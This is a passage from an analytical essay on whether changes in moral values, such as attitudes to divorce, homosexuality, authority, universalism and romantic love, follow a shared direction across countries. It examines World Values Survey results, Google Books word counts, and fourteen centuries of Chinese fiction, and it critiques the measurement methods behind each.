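| Responsibility is important in a child | Canada, 53% to 47% | Hong Kong, 19% to 52% | 34 to 5 points |

On homosexuality and divorce, both countries in each pair moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew. Australians came to value obedience less, while Pakistanis came to value it more. Canada and Hong Kong also moved in opposite directions on responsibility, but they ended up almost level. A study that measured only the gaps would count this as convergence, even though a forecaster who used Canada to predict Hong Kong would have got the direction of change wrong.

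Divergence could also be a stage on a shared path. If every country eventually comes to accept divorce but some start decades earlier, the gap between them grows as the early movers pull ahead and shrinks as the others catch up. The slowdown after the fifth wave fits that account, but it fits equally well if acceptance is nearing its maximum in the leading countries and not changing in the others. The only way to tell which is right is to see whether acceptance rises in the countries that lag behind.

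In every survey wave, similarity in income was the strongest correlate of similarity in values between countries. Within Europe, richer countries had values further from the world median. Jackson and Medvedev found no clear link like this in Asia or Africa, though they had fewer countries to compare there. They leave open whether wealth causes values to change, as modernization theories claim.

Differences in values between countries have become more strongly associated with physical distance. The standardized association rose from 0.13 in the third survey wave, the first with broad coverage, to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries in the same region have grown more alike, while values worldwide have diverged. A country's neighbours are therefore a better guide to its values than they used to be, which makes a forecast from a distant civilization harder to justify. Countries with similar religions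 also tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

### Where the direction is flat or reversed

A flat or reversed trend counts against a shared direction of value change, but a growing gap between countries doesn't. On the seven questions on which countries diverged most, average answers became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania, North America and South America, and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

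*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* gives individual scores on the full index for 29 countries that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political liberty, did not classify as free in 1995. Their average score went from 0.35 in the first survey to 0.36 in the latest, at least 15 years later. Colombia, Brazil and Vietnam rose by more than 0.05, the threshold that Alexander and colleagues used for sexual norms, and Bangladesh, Kyrgyzstan and Egypt fell by more than that. The other 23, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Russia, changed by 0.05 or less. Countries that were already free in 1995 did become more emancipative.

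A forecaster who predicted a rise everywhere would have been right about the direction in 19 of the 29 countries, but many of the increases are so small that a different sample might not have shown them. The table also leaves out Taiwan, which belongs to the same group and became much more liberal about sex and divorce. Adding it would barely change the average, but it is an important counterexample to the idea that values don't change outside the West.

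Welzel has published charts in which emancipative values do rise in these countries, but the charts include estimates as well as survey answers. According to the critique, his method of estimation is flawed because it treats today's differences between age groups as permanent differences between generations, then adds an automatic increase for every year that passes. If 70-year-olds are more conservative than 20-year-olds, the method implies that society was more conservative 50 years ago, although people may instead become more conservative as they age.

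Some of the estimates are hard to believe. They show Rwandans becoming more progressive during the civil war and genocide of the 1990s, and they rise in some large developing countries where the survey scores fell. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* concludes that the method would produce a rising trend from any data. This is slightly overstated, because the method could still produce a fall in a country whose young people were far more conservative than its old people. But the method has a rise built into it, so its estimates can't serve as evidence that countries are changing in the same direction.

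Answers to some individual questions also differ from the expected pattern. Hu and colleagues (2018) cite survey results from China, Japan and South Korea between 1990 and 2007, when all three countries became much richer. Agreement that family is important in life rose in China and Japan and held steady in South Korea. Someone who expected individualism to loosen family ties would have predicted a fall in all three.

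### China's liberal and conservative waves

In *China as Number One?* (Zhong and Inglehart, 2024), John James Kennedy compares six rounds of the World Values Survey in China. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

| Answer | 1990 | 1995 | 2001 | 2007 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is never acceptable | 90 | 81 | 82 | 62 | 48 | 67 |
| Divorce is never acceptable | 15 | 13 | 56 | 52 | 31 | 39 |
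| Greater respect for authority would be good | 24 | 41 | 53 | 43 | 41 | 61 |
| Would not want homosexual neighbours | 72 | 61 | 73 | 66 | 52 | 71 |
| Would not want neighbours of another religion | – | – | – | 16 | 9 | 31 |

All five percentages fell between 2007 and 2013 and rose between 2013 and 2018, so extending the first trend would have predicted the wrong direction for every one. Treated as vectors, the two sets of changes have a cosine similarity of about −0.73, which means the second was close to a reversal of the first. From 1990 to 2018, the Chinese became more accepting of homosexuality and also more favourable to authority, a combination that the English reader would not expect.

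Kennedy attributes the conservative turn to the policies and propaganda of the Communist Party under Xi Jinping, who has led it since 2012. The timing fits, and Kennedy finds no such turn in Hong Kong, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. But this is a single before-and-after comparison, and some of the swings in the Chinese data look too large to be changes of opinion alone. Outright rejection of divorce rose from 13 to 56 percent in six years, which suggests that the survey changed, perhaps in its wording or sample. Since all five answers moved together in 2018, a change in how the interviewers worked could also explain part of the conservative turn.

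Divorce in China also shows how much practices and values can differ. A 2003 law let couples divorce by mutual agreement without mediation, and the divorce rate then climbed. By the practice measures that Santos and colleagues used, this rise made China more individualist. Yet in 2007 more than half of Chinese respondents said that divorce was never acceptable.

A lasting Confucian culture does not explain the Chinese pattern well, because societies with much of the same heritage answered very differently. In the latest wave, 61 percent of Chinese respondents thought that greater respect for authority would be good, compared with 19 percent in Taiwan and 2 percent in Japan. In Taiwan, the share who considered homosexuality never acceptable fell from 64 percent in 1995 to 23 percent in 2012, then rose to 29 percent in the latest wave. Chinese respondents also put little emphasis on obedience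 in children. Only 8 percent named it as an important quality in 1990 and 6 percent in 2018, while about four in five chose independence both times.

Differences between generations seem to fit the emancipative account better. *Rethinking Modernization and Value Change in China* (2025) used the surveys from 2007, 2012 (which Kennedy dates to 2013) and 2018 to test a common claim that China's economic reforms led to a moral crisis. Post-reform generations had more emancipative and more diverse moral values than earlier ones, as well as higher moral standards. Standards also rose over time in the population as a whole. The study therefore describes a transformation of morality rather than a decline.

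*The Paradox of Progress* (Wu, 2025) examines political values in a different set of surveys, the Asian Barometer, from 2011 to 2019. Younger Chinese supported some liberal democratic values more than their elders did, but their overall outlook was closer to the modern authoritarian values that the Communist Party endorses. Wu argues that the Party's control over public discussion helps keep it there.

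These findings are compatible. A young person in Shanghai can accept a gay neighbour and still prefer one-party rule, so the same generation can look liberal on moral questions but not on political ones. Younger people can also be more liberal than their parents in every survey while the whole population becomes more conservative from one survey to the next. Kennedy's figures for 2018 fit this pattern. Respondents had become more conservative overall, but younger and better-educated people were much more accepting of homosexuality. If the difference between generations lasts, China should slowly become more emancipative as older people die. If the swing after 2013 was real, politics can outweigh this slow change for years at a time.

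### Do the questions measure the same thing everywhere?

In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods questioned whether the survey's value scales are comparable between countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested Welzel's index and found that it mixes different kinds of value and lacks measurement invariance across both countries and cultural zones. The part concerned with "pro-choice" values was consistent enough for researchers to compare it validly between countries.

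Alexander and colleagues similarly report that acceptance of sexual freedoms correlates only weakly with the index's other three components among individuals (0.23 to 0.33), so people who accept divorce are not much more likely than others to favour free speech or independence in children. The correlations are much higher among country averages (0.59 to 0.73). The index may therefore summarise differences between countries reasonably well but describe any one person's outlook poorly.

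In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), a reply to Alemán and Woods, Welzel and Inglehart argue that researchers rely too much on internal convergence, meaning whether the answers to different questions go together in the same way in every country. They think an index should be tested mainly by external linkage, meaning whether it is related to other features of a society as theory predicts. On this view, an index can be useful even if the answers it combines don't go together in the same way everywhere.

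By that standard the index has a mixed record. Acceptance of sexual freedoms is higher in countries where people live longer, have more education and earn more, as Alexander and colleagues predicted. The link with democracy over time is much weaker. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* identified countries that were more or less democratic in 2013 than their emancipative values implied, and checked whether they had moved toward the expected level by 2020. Across 77 countries, the size of the mismatch explained about 1 percent of the variation in how democracy changed over that period. Seven years is a short time for a test, and democracy was declining on average, but a good predictor should have explained more of the variation.

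For the direction of change, some failures of invariance matter less than others. Suppose that a country's observed score is

observed score = a + b × v

where v is the value that researchers want to measure, a is a constant tendency to answer high or low, and b is how strongly the answers respond to the value. When they subtract an earlier score from a later one, a drops out and leaves b times the change in v. If people in one country always give more conservative answers than they believe, its level will be wrong but its direction will not. If b differs between countries, the sizes of their changes are not comparable, so countries can seem to diverge when they have changed equally. The sign of each change is still correct as long as b is positive.

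The evidence for a shared direction is therefore stronger than the evidence for divergence, provided that a and b stay the same over time, which they may not. If Chinese respondents in 2018 had become more reluctant to give a stranger a liberal answer, the results would look the same as if their values had become more conservative.

Newer data will help with some of these questions. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey was due to run until 2026, and results have started to appear for single countries. The Greek organization diaNEOsis has published findings from 2025 that show more interest in politics than in the previous wave, but this is little evidence of moral change. The European Values Study, a related survey, began a new round in December 2025. The Policy Institute at King's received £1 million to carry out the next wave in Britain in 2026. A new Chinese sample would be especially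 useful. If about two-thirds of respondents still said that homosexuality is never acceptable, the 2018 result would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of fieldwork.

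## Moral language in two centuries of books in several languages

Surveys cover too short a period to show whether the changes they record continue an older trend or reverse one. Google's collection of scanned books includes large numbers in several European languages from 1800 onward. Researchers have used it to test the best-known claim about the long-run direction of moral change, the expanding circle hypothesis.

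The philosopher Peter Singer set out the hypothesis in a 1981 book, *The Expanding Circle*. According to Singer, people at first cared only about their family and tribe, later about their nation and race, and are slowly coming to care about everyone. He thinks reasoning drives this expansion, because people who have to justify their conduct with reasons others can accept find it hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within their own group. If he is right, the same direction should appear outside the West, because people reason everywhere.

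Supporters point to the abolition of slavery, universal suffrage and decolonization, but the world wars and the Holocaust happened in the same two centuries. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes the rival view that some groups gain moral standing while others lose it, in no predictable direction.

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the classic version, concern grows fastest for those at the edge of the circle, such as strangers and animals. In the other, which the paper likens to a rising tide, concern grows about equally for everyone, including one's own family. Only the classic version narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders. It implies fairly clearly that, in books, words for values that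 apply to anyone should become more common relative to words for values tied to a particular group.

### Universal words lost ground in six languages

Jetter (2026), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, tested this prediction on 15 million books from 1800 to 2000. The test uses word lists from Moral Foundations Theory. Words about care and fairness, such as "safe", "cruel", "equal" and "unjust", count as universal, because these values apply whoever is involved. Words about loyalty and authority, such as "nation", "traitor", "obey" and "law", count as communal, because these values depend on a group or relationship. Words for virtues and vices count alike. The score for each language and year is

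net universal language = share of universal words − share of communal words

where both shares are percentages of all the words printed that year. The English lists have 96 universal and 134 communal entries, many of them stems that cover several words. Professional translators and native speakers produced the lists for the other languages.

The details in the table come from Jetter (2024), the working paper of the same title. The change in communal words is measured from the first decade of the nineteenth century to the last decade of the twentieth.

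| Language | Books (millions) | Universal words, average share | Communal words, average share | Change in communal words | Most frequent universal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 6.8 | 0.33% | 0.66% | +11% | war |
| British English | 1.7 | 0.31% | 0.56% | +16% | war |
| French | 2.2 | 0.84% | 1.17% | +20% | droit (right, law) |
| Spanish | 1.2 | 1.53% | 3.62% | +23% | bien (well, good) |
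| German | 2.4 | 0.62% | 0.99% | roughly flat | gerecht (just) |
| Italian | 0.8 | 1.26% | 3.25% | roughly flat | fare (do, make) |

In all six languages, universal words became rarer and the net score fell by two to three standard deviations. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39 to 0.33 percent of all words while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 percent, so the net score fell from −0.26 to −0.39.

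The decline of two to three standard deviations is measured against how much the score varied over time within one language. A perfectly straight decline over these two centuries would come out at about 3.3 standard deviations, however small it was. The figure therefore shows that the decline was fairly steady, but not how large it was. To give a sense of its size, Jetter compares two inaugural addresses. Donald Trump's in 2017 had 19 percent fewer universal words than Barack Obama's in 2013, while universal words in American books fell by 15 percent over two centuries.

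Jetter ran three checks, and the score still fell in each. One removed the three most frequent universal words in each language, one capped the number of books per year at 6,000 so that later decades would not dominate, and one used only fiction.

In one respect, the English direction transfers well. Someone who had used it to predict whether the net score would rise or fall in French, Spanish, German and Italian would have been right every time. But it is the opposite of the direction that Singer's hypothesis implies and that the English reader would have taken from the end of slavery and the vote for women. The agreement between languages is therefore no evidence for the usual story about what they agree on. (Five neighbouring languages whose speakers constantly translated one another's books are also far from five independent cases.)

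Jetter also tested Singer's explanation, using causal words, such as "because" and "effect", as a stand-in for reasoning. In years when causal words became more common, both universal and communal words did too, but the net score fell. Jetter concludes that reason may promote both kinds of morality, and the communal kind more strongly.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the working paper, a 10 percent rise in causal words goes with a rise of about 6 percent in both universal words and communal words. Since communal words are twice as common as universal words in American English, equal percentage increases widen the gap and lower the net score. The list of causal words is also a rough measure of reasoning, because it includes "make", "use" and "change".

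### The last few decades point the other way

In the second half of the twentieth century, the net score began to rise in American English, British English, French and Italian. Jetter suggests that so many recent writers believe in the expanding circle because universal language became more common during their lifetimes.

An AI system that learned only from books published since about 1970 would probably infer that moral universalism is rising, while one that learned from the full two centuries would infer that it is falling. Both would describe their records correctly, but neither could tell from those records alone whether the recent upturn is lasting or temporary. The value surveys cover only the years after the upturn began.

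Trends in English moral language reversed so often in the twentieth century that a single direction describes them poorly. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, followed 304 moral words and stems in English books from 1900 to 2007. They scaled each entry to its own peak, so that rare words counted as much as common ones, then averaged the entries in each of six sets. The last column gives the share of each set's variation over time that a straight line explains.

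| Set of words | Course from 1900 to 2007 | Straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the group | Rose throughout | 94% |
| General morality ("good", "evil") | Fell until about 1980, then rose sharply | 84% |
| Purity | Fell until about 1980, then rose | 77% |
| Authority | Fell until 1950, peaked in the late 1960s, fell again | 13% |
| Fairness | Mostly flat, fell from the late 1970s | 6% |
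| Harm and care | Fell slightly until about 1960, rose steeply from 1980 | 0.3% |

The second row should worry a forecaster most. General moral language had declined for eighty years by 1980, and almost anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further fall, but it rebounded steeply. Wheeler and colleagues tentatively link the rebound to the conservative revival under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher and to growing political polarization, but their only evidence is the timing.

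They had expected words about individual welfare and rights to rise and words about social order to decline. Instead, loyalty words rose while purity words fell, and harm and fairness words, which are supposed to belong together, moved in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.64). This makes Jetter's score harder to interpret, because it adds care to fairness and loyalty to authority. When the parts of a sum move in different directions, its trend depends on which part has the most frequent words.

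### How much can Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books add?

In the published article, Jetter reports the same decline in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books. Of the study's results, these bear most directly on transfer beyond the West, but they rest on by far the least data. The working paper left these languages out because Google holds so few of their early books. For 1800 to 1819, it has 722 in Russian, 248 in Chinese and 84 in Hebrew, compared with 12,707 in Spanish, the smallest collection among the six main languages.

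That is about twelve Chinese books and four Hebrew books per year. With so few, a single legal commentary or collection of sermons can shift a whole year's score, and the starting point of the trend depends on which books happened to reach a library that Google scanned.

The languages also changed. Chinese authors mostly wrote in the classical language until the early twentieth century, then switched to a written language much closer to everyday speech. Hebrew was mainly a language of religion and scholarship in 1800 and is now also used in newspapers and novels. A list of modern moral words will therefore match the early books differently from the late ones, even if people's values stayed the same. The Chinese and Hebrew results are compatible with a worldwide decline in universal language, but are weak evidence for one.

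In recent decades, Chinese books fit the usual expectation better. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study in which words linked to individualism and materialism became more common in Chinese books between 1970 and 2008, while words linked to collectivist values became rarer. Yet in the survey data that Santos and colleagues analysed, China was one of the few countries where values became less individualist. The periods and measures differ, but at least one of the two records must poorly reflect what most Chinese people thought.

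In *Moral attitudes towards effort and efficiency*, Chen, Sun and Yu (2024) avoid some of these problems by using a long Chinese series from a single source. They compare the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 1950 to 2021 with speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2011. They study whether people admire hard work even when it achieves little, which none of Jetter's lists covers. They built word lists for effort and efficiency separately in each language and measured how close each concept was to a list of moral words in each year.

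They then compared the rises and falls with major events in each country. They also tested whether changes in collectivism, or in how loosely a society enforces its norms, help predict later changes in the moral value of effort, or the reverse. They found such associations, which suggests that the moral value of effort depends partly on a society's circumstances.

The two sources are a poor match, however, because members of Congress argue with one another in public, while the *People's Daily* prints what the Party wants people to believe. A change in the Chinese series may reflect a change in policy that few readers shared. The series also overlap for only about sixty years, and one pair of values can't establish a general direction.

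### What the word lists count

Some words on Jetter's lists are odd measures of their categories. "War" counts as universal because it is a harm, so a proud history of a victorious army raises the score for universalism. The word makes up about a tenth of all universal language in American books. "Protest", "riot" and "rebel" count as communal because they concern authority, and "segregation" is also on the communal list. A sympathetic book about the American civil rights movement would therefore score communal points on almost every page, though it would also score universal ones for "rights" and "equal". Even "individual" is listed as communal, as an opposite of loyalty, so the spread of individualism would register as a rise in communal morality.

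Wheeler and colleagues found that the late-1960s peak in authority words in English books came largely from words such as "defy", "disobey" and "rebel". Writers discussed authority more because so many people were challenging it. A forecaster who read the peak as growing respect for hierarchy would have been wrong.

Translation adds further errors. The most frequent universal entry in Italian is "fare", the ordinary verb for doing or making, which accounts for more than a quarter of the Italian total. Spanish books appear to contain five times as much universal language as British ones, surely because of differences between the lists rather than the peoples. Jetter sensibly standardizes each language separately and compares only trends, which removes any constant error. This doesn't correct for "fare" becoming rarer for stylistic reasons, but Jetter's check without the three most frequent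 entries covers the worst cases.

Words also change meaning. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 800 English words that now have a moral sense and found that many acquired it by moving from concrete to abstract meanings. "Discrimination" usually meant telling things apart in the early nineteenth century and now usually means unjust treatment. The word is on Jetter's universal list, so praise for a critic's fine discrimination in 1820 counts as concern for fairness.

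If many entries gained their moral sense after 1800, the counts overstate how much moral language the early books contained. This would exaggerate the decline in universal words and hide part of the increase in communal words. The two errors shift the net score in opposite directions, and only tracing every word would show which is larger.

Measurement is even harder in a more distant language. In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2025) tested how well different methods identify moral values in Chinese text. Their hardest test used sentences from Chinese news websites that native speakers had labelled. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. A perfect score is 1.

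| Method | All five values | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Chinese word list | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Best English tool on translated text | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, further trained on English and translated examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

A word list made for Chinese was barely better than guessing at recognising loyalty and authority, and the best English tool did worse than guessing on loyalty. Loyalty and authority are the two values on the communal side of Jetter's score. Cheng and Hale see the loyalty result as a loss of cultural meaning in translation, since earlier research found that people in Asia tend to value loyalty more than people in the West do.

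The test is somewhat harsh. The native speakers had labelled the sentences with the Chinese government's official "core socialist values", which Cheng and Hale then matched to the five moral foundations, so some of the errors may come from the matching. The word list did much better (0.73) on short scenarios that Chinese speakers had written to illustrate each value. Averaging over thousands of books also tends to cancel out random mistakes about single sentences, but not systematic ones, because a list that misses the usual Chinese ways of expressing loyalty will miss them in every book.

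The language model did far better, which suggests that future studies should rely less on word lists. But it was still weak on authority, and Cheng and Hale recommend that people who know the culture check its results.

### Which books were printed, and which were scanned

The mix of texts in Google's English collection changes over time, as it does in ProgressGym's. It contains more and more scientific literature through the twentieth century, and scientists rarely write about cruelty or justice. Jetter's figures for American books also suggest a changing mix. The share of religious words fell from about one word in 100 to one in 435, while causal words rose from one in 100 to one in 75, as would happen if technical books replaced religious ones.

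The test on fiction is Jetter's best answer to this objection, because it compares fiction only with fiction. However, Google offers its fiction collection and its collection with a cap on books per year only in English. The checks therefore support the decline in English but leave the declines in French, Spanish, German and Italian open to the objection. If scientific and technical books displaced religious ones all over Europe, the declines could match because the mix of books changed in the same way in each language.

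Governments have also controlled what could appear in print. Younes (2019), in *State-of-the-art research using the Google Books Ngram Viewer*, found that German-language books became more individualist between 1800 and 2000, but the trend reversed before and during the Second World War. Religious words declined over the long run but also recovered in those years, particularly in German and Italian. Younes interprets the German reversal as a turn toward collectivism during a crisis, but warns researchers to allow for censorship and propaganda. The two explanations are nearly impossible to separate by counting words in Germany after 1933, because the Nazi regime banned authors who would have written differently.

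Chinese books raise the same difficulty. Hart, Chiu and Epstein (2024) recount in *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* that the word "Tiananmen" became more common in books after the demonstrations there, except in books published in China. Younes found that words for positive emotions became more common in Chinese books between 1970 and 2008 while words for negative emotions became rarer, and interpreted this as a sign of growing individualism. But 1970 fell in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, when official publications were full of denunciations, so some of the change may only reflect the end of that campaign.

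### Can word frequency measure moral concern?

Even a perfect word list applied to a perfect library would measure only how often authors raise a subject, not what they think about it. People may write most about cruelty when they are starting to object to it, and stop once it is rare. In the Bible, by Jetter's count, 0.26 percent of the words in the New Testament are on the universal list, almost the same as in the Old Testament and less than in the average British book. Yet Paul's statement in Galatians that there is neither Jew nor Greek, one of the most famous expressions of moral universalism, contains no words from that list.

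The trend also depends on how researchers add up the words. Jetter summed the words' raw shares, so a few common words dominate the result. Hart and colleagues gave every word and phrase equal weight and used a newer, longer list. They also corrected for the growth of vocabulary, because new words reduce each existing word's share of the total. With these choices, moral language generally became more common over the twentieth century in American, British and Spanish-language books.

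This is not a direct contradiction, because Hart and colleagues did not subtract communal words from universal ones and their series starts in 1900. Growth in vocabulary could explain part of the fall in universal words, but not the fall in Jetter's net score. If it reduced both kinds of word by the same percentage, the gap between them would shrink and the net score would rise.

A larger problem is that Jetter's score does not measure who receives the concern. Suppose a million words of text from 1820 mention compassion 100 times, with 5 of those mentions concerning strangers or animals, and a million words from 1990 mention it 60 times, with 30 concerning strangers or animals. Jetter's method would record a decline because the word has become 40 percent rarer, even though mentions of compassion for outsiders have become six times as common and the moral circle has plainly expanded.

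Leach and colleagues measured the moral circle more directly. They chose 84 English words for possible objects of concern, 14 in each of six groups: family, allies and associates, marginalized people, outsiders, animals and the environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they used word embeddings to calculate each word's closeness to words such as "care" and "sympathy", and subtracted its closeness to words such as "apathy" and "disregard". A positive score for "stranger" means that writers associated the word more with concern than with indifference.

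Over time, the words for people, animals and the environment all became more closely associated with concern. Jetter's score suggests the opposite, but both results can be right, as the compassion example shows. The overall increase is as consistent with a general rise in concern as with an expanding moral circle.

Nearby words can also mislead here, so Ramezani and colleagues based HistMoral on word associations. "Elderly" and "disabled", both on the list of marginalized people, now often appear near "care" because care is an industry. In HistMoral's results, a concept's moral relevance correlated at only 0.53 with how often it appeared near moral words, and the correlation was close to zero for names of diseases.

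The approach of Leach and colleagues is still the better test of the expanding circle, because it at least takes into account whom the concern is for. But their evidence comes only from English. The agreement across languages rests on Jetter's score, which can't distinguish concern for strangers from concern for kin.

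## Older literary and historical records from China and other regions

The multilingual book counts start in 1800, when European empires, traders and missionaries were carrying Western ideas to much of the world. If a Chinese novel of 1925 praises marriage for love, its author may have found the idea in a translated European novel. An author writing in 1650 is very unlikely to have done so, because the first Western novels appeared in Chinese only at the end of the nineteenth century, according to Zhong and colleagues. When records this old show the same change as English ones, imitation of the modern West is unlikely to be the reason, although older contacts, such as trade across Central Asia, could still explain it.

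Old records also include long economic declines, which can help separate the effect of time on values from the effect of wealth. It is hard to tell the two apart using British and American books, because both countries grew richer for most of the past two centuries. Chinese records cover several long booms and declines.

### Love stories since the Bronze Age

Historians have noted since the late nineteenth century that love became more important in medieval European literature. More recent work found similar increases in Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Indian and Japanese culture. In *The cultural evolution of love in literary history*, Baumard, Huillery and colleagues (2022) looked for a common cause. Their database of literary fiction covers 77 periods across 19 regions over 3,800 years, from the Middle Bronze Age to early modern times.

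The team coded plots because words for love differ between languages and people in some cultures don't talk about love openly. They searched Wikipedia's descriptions of the works for love at first sight, tragic separation, faithful love and suicide for love, Baumard explains in the Institut Jean Nicod's *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022). These elements stand for parts of romantic attachment, such as idealizing the partner and committing for the long term. Coding plots lets researchers compare Tristan and Iseult with the Arabic Layla and Majnun or the Indian Nala and Damayanti. But relying on Wikipedia limits the data to what its modern writers thought worth mentioning.

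Love became more common in Eurasian fiction over the past thousand years, but it had also risen earlier, in ancient Greece, Rome and classical India. Fiction from more economically developed societies generally contained more love.

Baumard and colleagues tested whether development was the cause by studying the spread of the heavy plough, which helped some regions of medieval Europe more than others because of their soil. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the favoured regions with the change elsewhere. Suppose love stories rose from 10 to 25 percent of all fiction in the favoured regions and from 10 to 15 percent in the others. The favoured regions would probably have seen the same 5-point rise without the plough, so the researchers would attribute the remaining 10 points to it. In the real data, the regions that gained more from the plough also developed more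 romantic literature.

Love stories don't affect the soil, so the comparison rules out the possibility that they made these regions rich. It is weaker evidence that wealth itself changed the fiction, because the plough may also have changed landholding, towns or the division of work between men and women, and any of these could have affected fiction. The comparison covers only Europe. The evidence from the other civilizations is just a correlation, so the causal claim has not yet been tested outside the West.

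The team also built statistical models to separate the effect of development from that of diffusion, the spread of stories and tastes between cultures. The models treat the importance of love in each place and period as a hidden quantity that surviving fiction reflects imperfectly, and estimate how much each influence contributed to it. *Love and economic development* (Bille, 2022), a commentary on the study, presents the two influences as competing hypotheses to be tested with the data. They are hard to separate because a trade route brings both money and foreign stories. When Baumard argues for development in the interview, he relies on the plough as evidence.

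Love is a cultural value, and its place in fiction is at best indirect evidence about morality. Tristan and Iseult are adulterers, and a medieval audience could weep for them without approving of adultery. An increase in love stories would amount to moral change if people also came to believe, for instance, that parents should not choose their children's spouses, but we can't learn that from plot summaries. According to histories of Greece, Rome, Europe, China and Japan, attitudes toward children were more positive in periods with more love in their literature. This is closer to a moral change, but it is another correlation.

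### Fourteen centuries of Chinese fiction

In *The evolution of romantic love in Chinese fiction*, Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard (2023) followed a single civilization from the founding of the Tang dynasty in 618 to 2022. Their database has 3,496 works, from Tang short stories to television series. Because the Chinese language changed so much, they counted words for love in modern summaries of the works, which they took from Wikipedia, the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and literary scholars. For the 334 works with both a summary and a full text, the frequencies of love words in the two correlated at 0.53.

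Love was fairly prominent in the ninth century, declined, and then rose until the middle of the eighteenth century. It fell again, revived after the end of the empire in 1912, and rose from the 1970s until a drop after 2010. A forecast based on this record therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen. The researchers' model implies that love words became about 8 percent more frequent per century when it is fitted to the years from 618 to 1799, and about 8 percent more frequent per decade when it is fitted to the years since 1978.

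The researchers then added GDP per person to a model of the whole period. An extra $10,000 per person went with about 40 percent more love words, and the remaining trend over time was about 1 percent per century, not clearly different from zero (p = 0.17). If this is right, love in the Chinese record rises and falls with prosperity and has no separate direction. Someone in 1750 who extended the trend would have predicted ever more love in Chinese fiction. To use the link with prosperity instead, they would have needed to predict the economic decline of the nineteenth century.

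The data support this rule less firmly than the p-value suggests. About half of the summaries describe works from after 1978, when GDP was so closely correlated with the year (0.97) that the data can hardly separate the two. Separating them therefore depends mostly on the earlier centuries, for which estimates of Chinese GDP are so sparse that the researchers filled in many of the gaps themselves.

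In 2025, Zhong and colleagues extended the method to nine values. They called a value modern if words for it became more common in Chinese fiction between 1978 and 2022, and traditional if they became rarer. This definition guarantees that the most recent decades look like modernization, but the earlier centuries are a useful test of whether a direction taken from one period holds in another. The researchers concentrated on the years since 1450 because only 368 works in the database are older. The last column of the table covers a separate collection of 3,338 modern works.

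| Value | Change, 1978–2022 | Seventeenth and eighteenth centuries | Change with rising GDP in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Up | Up | Up |
| Open-mindedness | Up | Up | Up |
| Friendship | Up | Up | Down |
| Reciprocal cooperation | Up | Up | Down |
| Self-development | Up | Rose only in the twentieth century | No clear link |
| Honour | Down | Still prominent | Down |
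| Intensive kinship | Down | Still prominent | Down |
| Decency | Down | Still prominent | No clear link |
| Tightness (strict social norms) | Down | Peaked only in the 1940s and 1950s | Down |

Four of the five modern values rose in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when China's economy was growing. Jesuit missionaries had reached Beijing, but they influenced only a small circle of scholars and mainly translated works on astronomy, maps and mathematics. The rise in these values is therefore the best evidence so far that part of the familiar direction can appear without Western influence. The values then declined in the nineteenth century along with the economy, which is evidence that the direction can also reverse.

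The other half of the direction, a decline in traditional values, came later. Honour, kinship and decency kept their place in fiction until the late nineteenth century and then declined rapidly until the 1950s. Prosperity doesn't explain that timing well, because China had little sustained economic growth in those decades. But Western novels arrived in the same period, and reformers attacked the Confucian family. The Chinese record therefore fits an account in which prosperity encouraged new values, and foreign ideas or political upheaval later weakened the old ones. Zhong and colleagues emphasize prosperity throughout, though they note that new values can appear without displacing traditional ones.

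Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore share much of mainland China's literary heritage but became rich earlier. In these societies, five of the nine values moved in the direction we would expect from the mainland's recent changes, while friendship and cooperation moved the opposite way. That is a modest success rate for such closely related societies.

Retellings of the same story allow a closer comparison. In a Tang tale, the heroine Yingying at first rejects a scholar's advances, and the affair ends unhappily. A play from the Yuan dynasty (1271 to 1368) makes her passionate and gives the couple a happy ending. Zhong and colleagues compared 580 such adaptations with their originals. Versions from more prosperous times contained more open-mindedness, friendship and self-development and less tightness. Films and television series contain more romance than books, and after adjusting for the change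 of medium, they found no clear effect for love.

Poetry also complicates the link with prosperity. Xue finds that favourable references to merchants and markets rose around the Song dynasty, when trade and towns were expanding quickly. Modernization theory predicts this, but the rise in filial piety came at about the same time, as Neo-Confucian thinkers put family ethics at the centre of their teaching.

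Western books look much steadier over a similar span. Stefanski (2026), in *Cultural Capital and the Productivity of Ideas*, used language models to classify whether each of about 23,000 books from the Western canon endorses, rejects or merely depicts values such as hierarchy. Separating endorsement from depiction can reverse a result. A count of words about power gives the autobiography of Venture Smith, who bought his own freedom from slavery in New England, a hierarchy score of 100 and Machiavelli's *The Prince* a score of 66.7. When the models assessed endorsement, Smith's book scored 0 and Machiavelli's scored 100.

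Stefanski divides the scores for hierarchy and fear of uncertainty by those for individualism and long-term planning. This ratio fell by 51 percent between 1000 and 1920. But the contrast with China is partly a product of the method, because Stefanski adds each book's scores to a stock inherited from earlier books, which smooths out short reversals. A Chinese series built the same way would also look steadier.

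### Giving old texts a modern questionnaire

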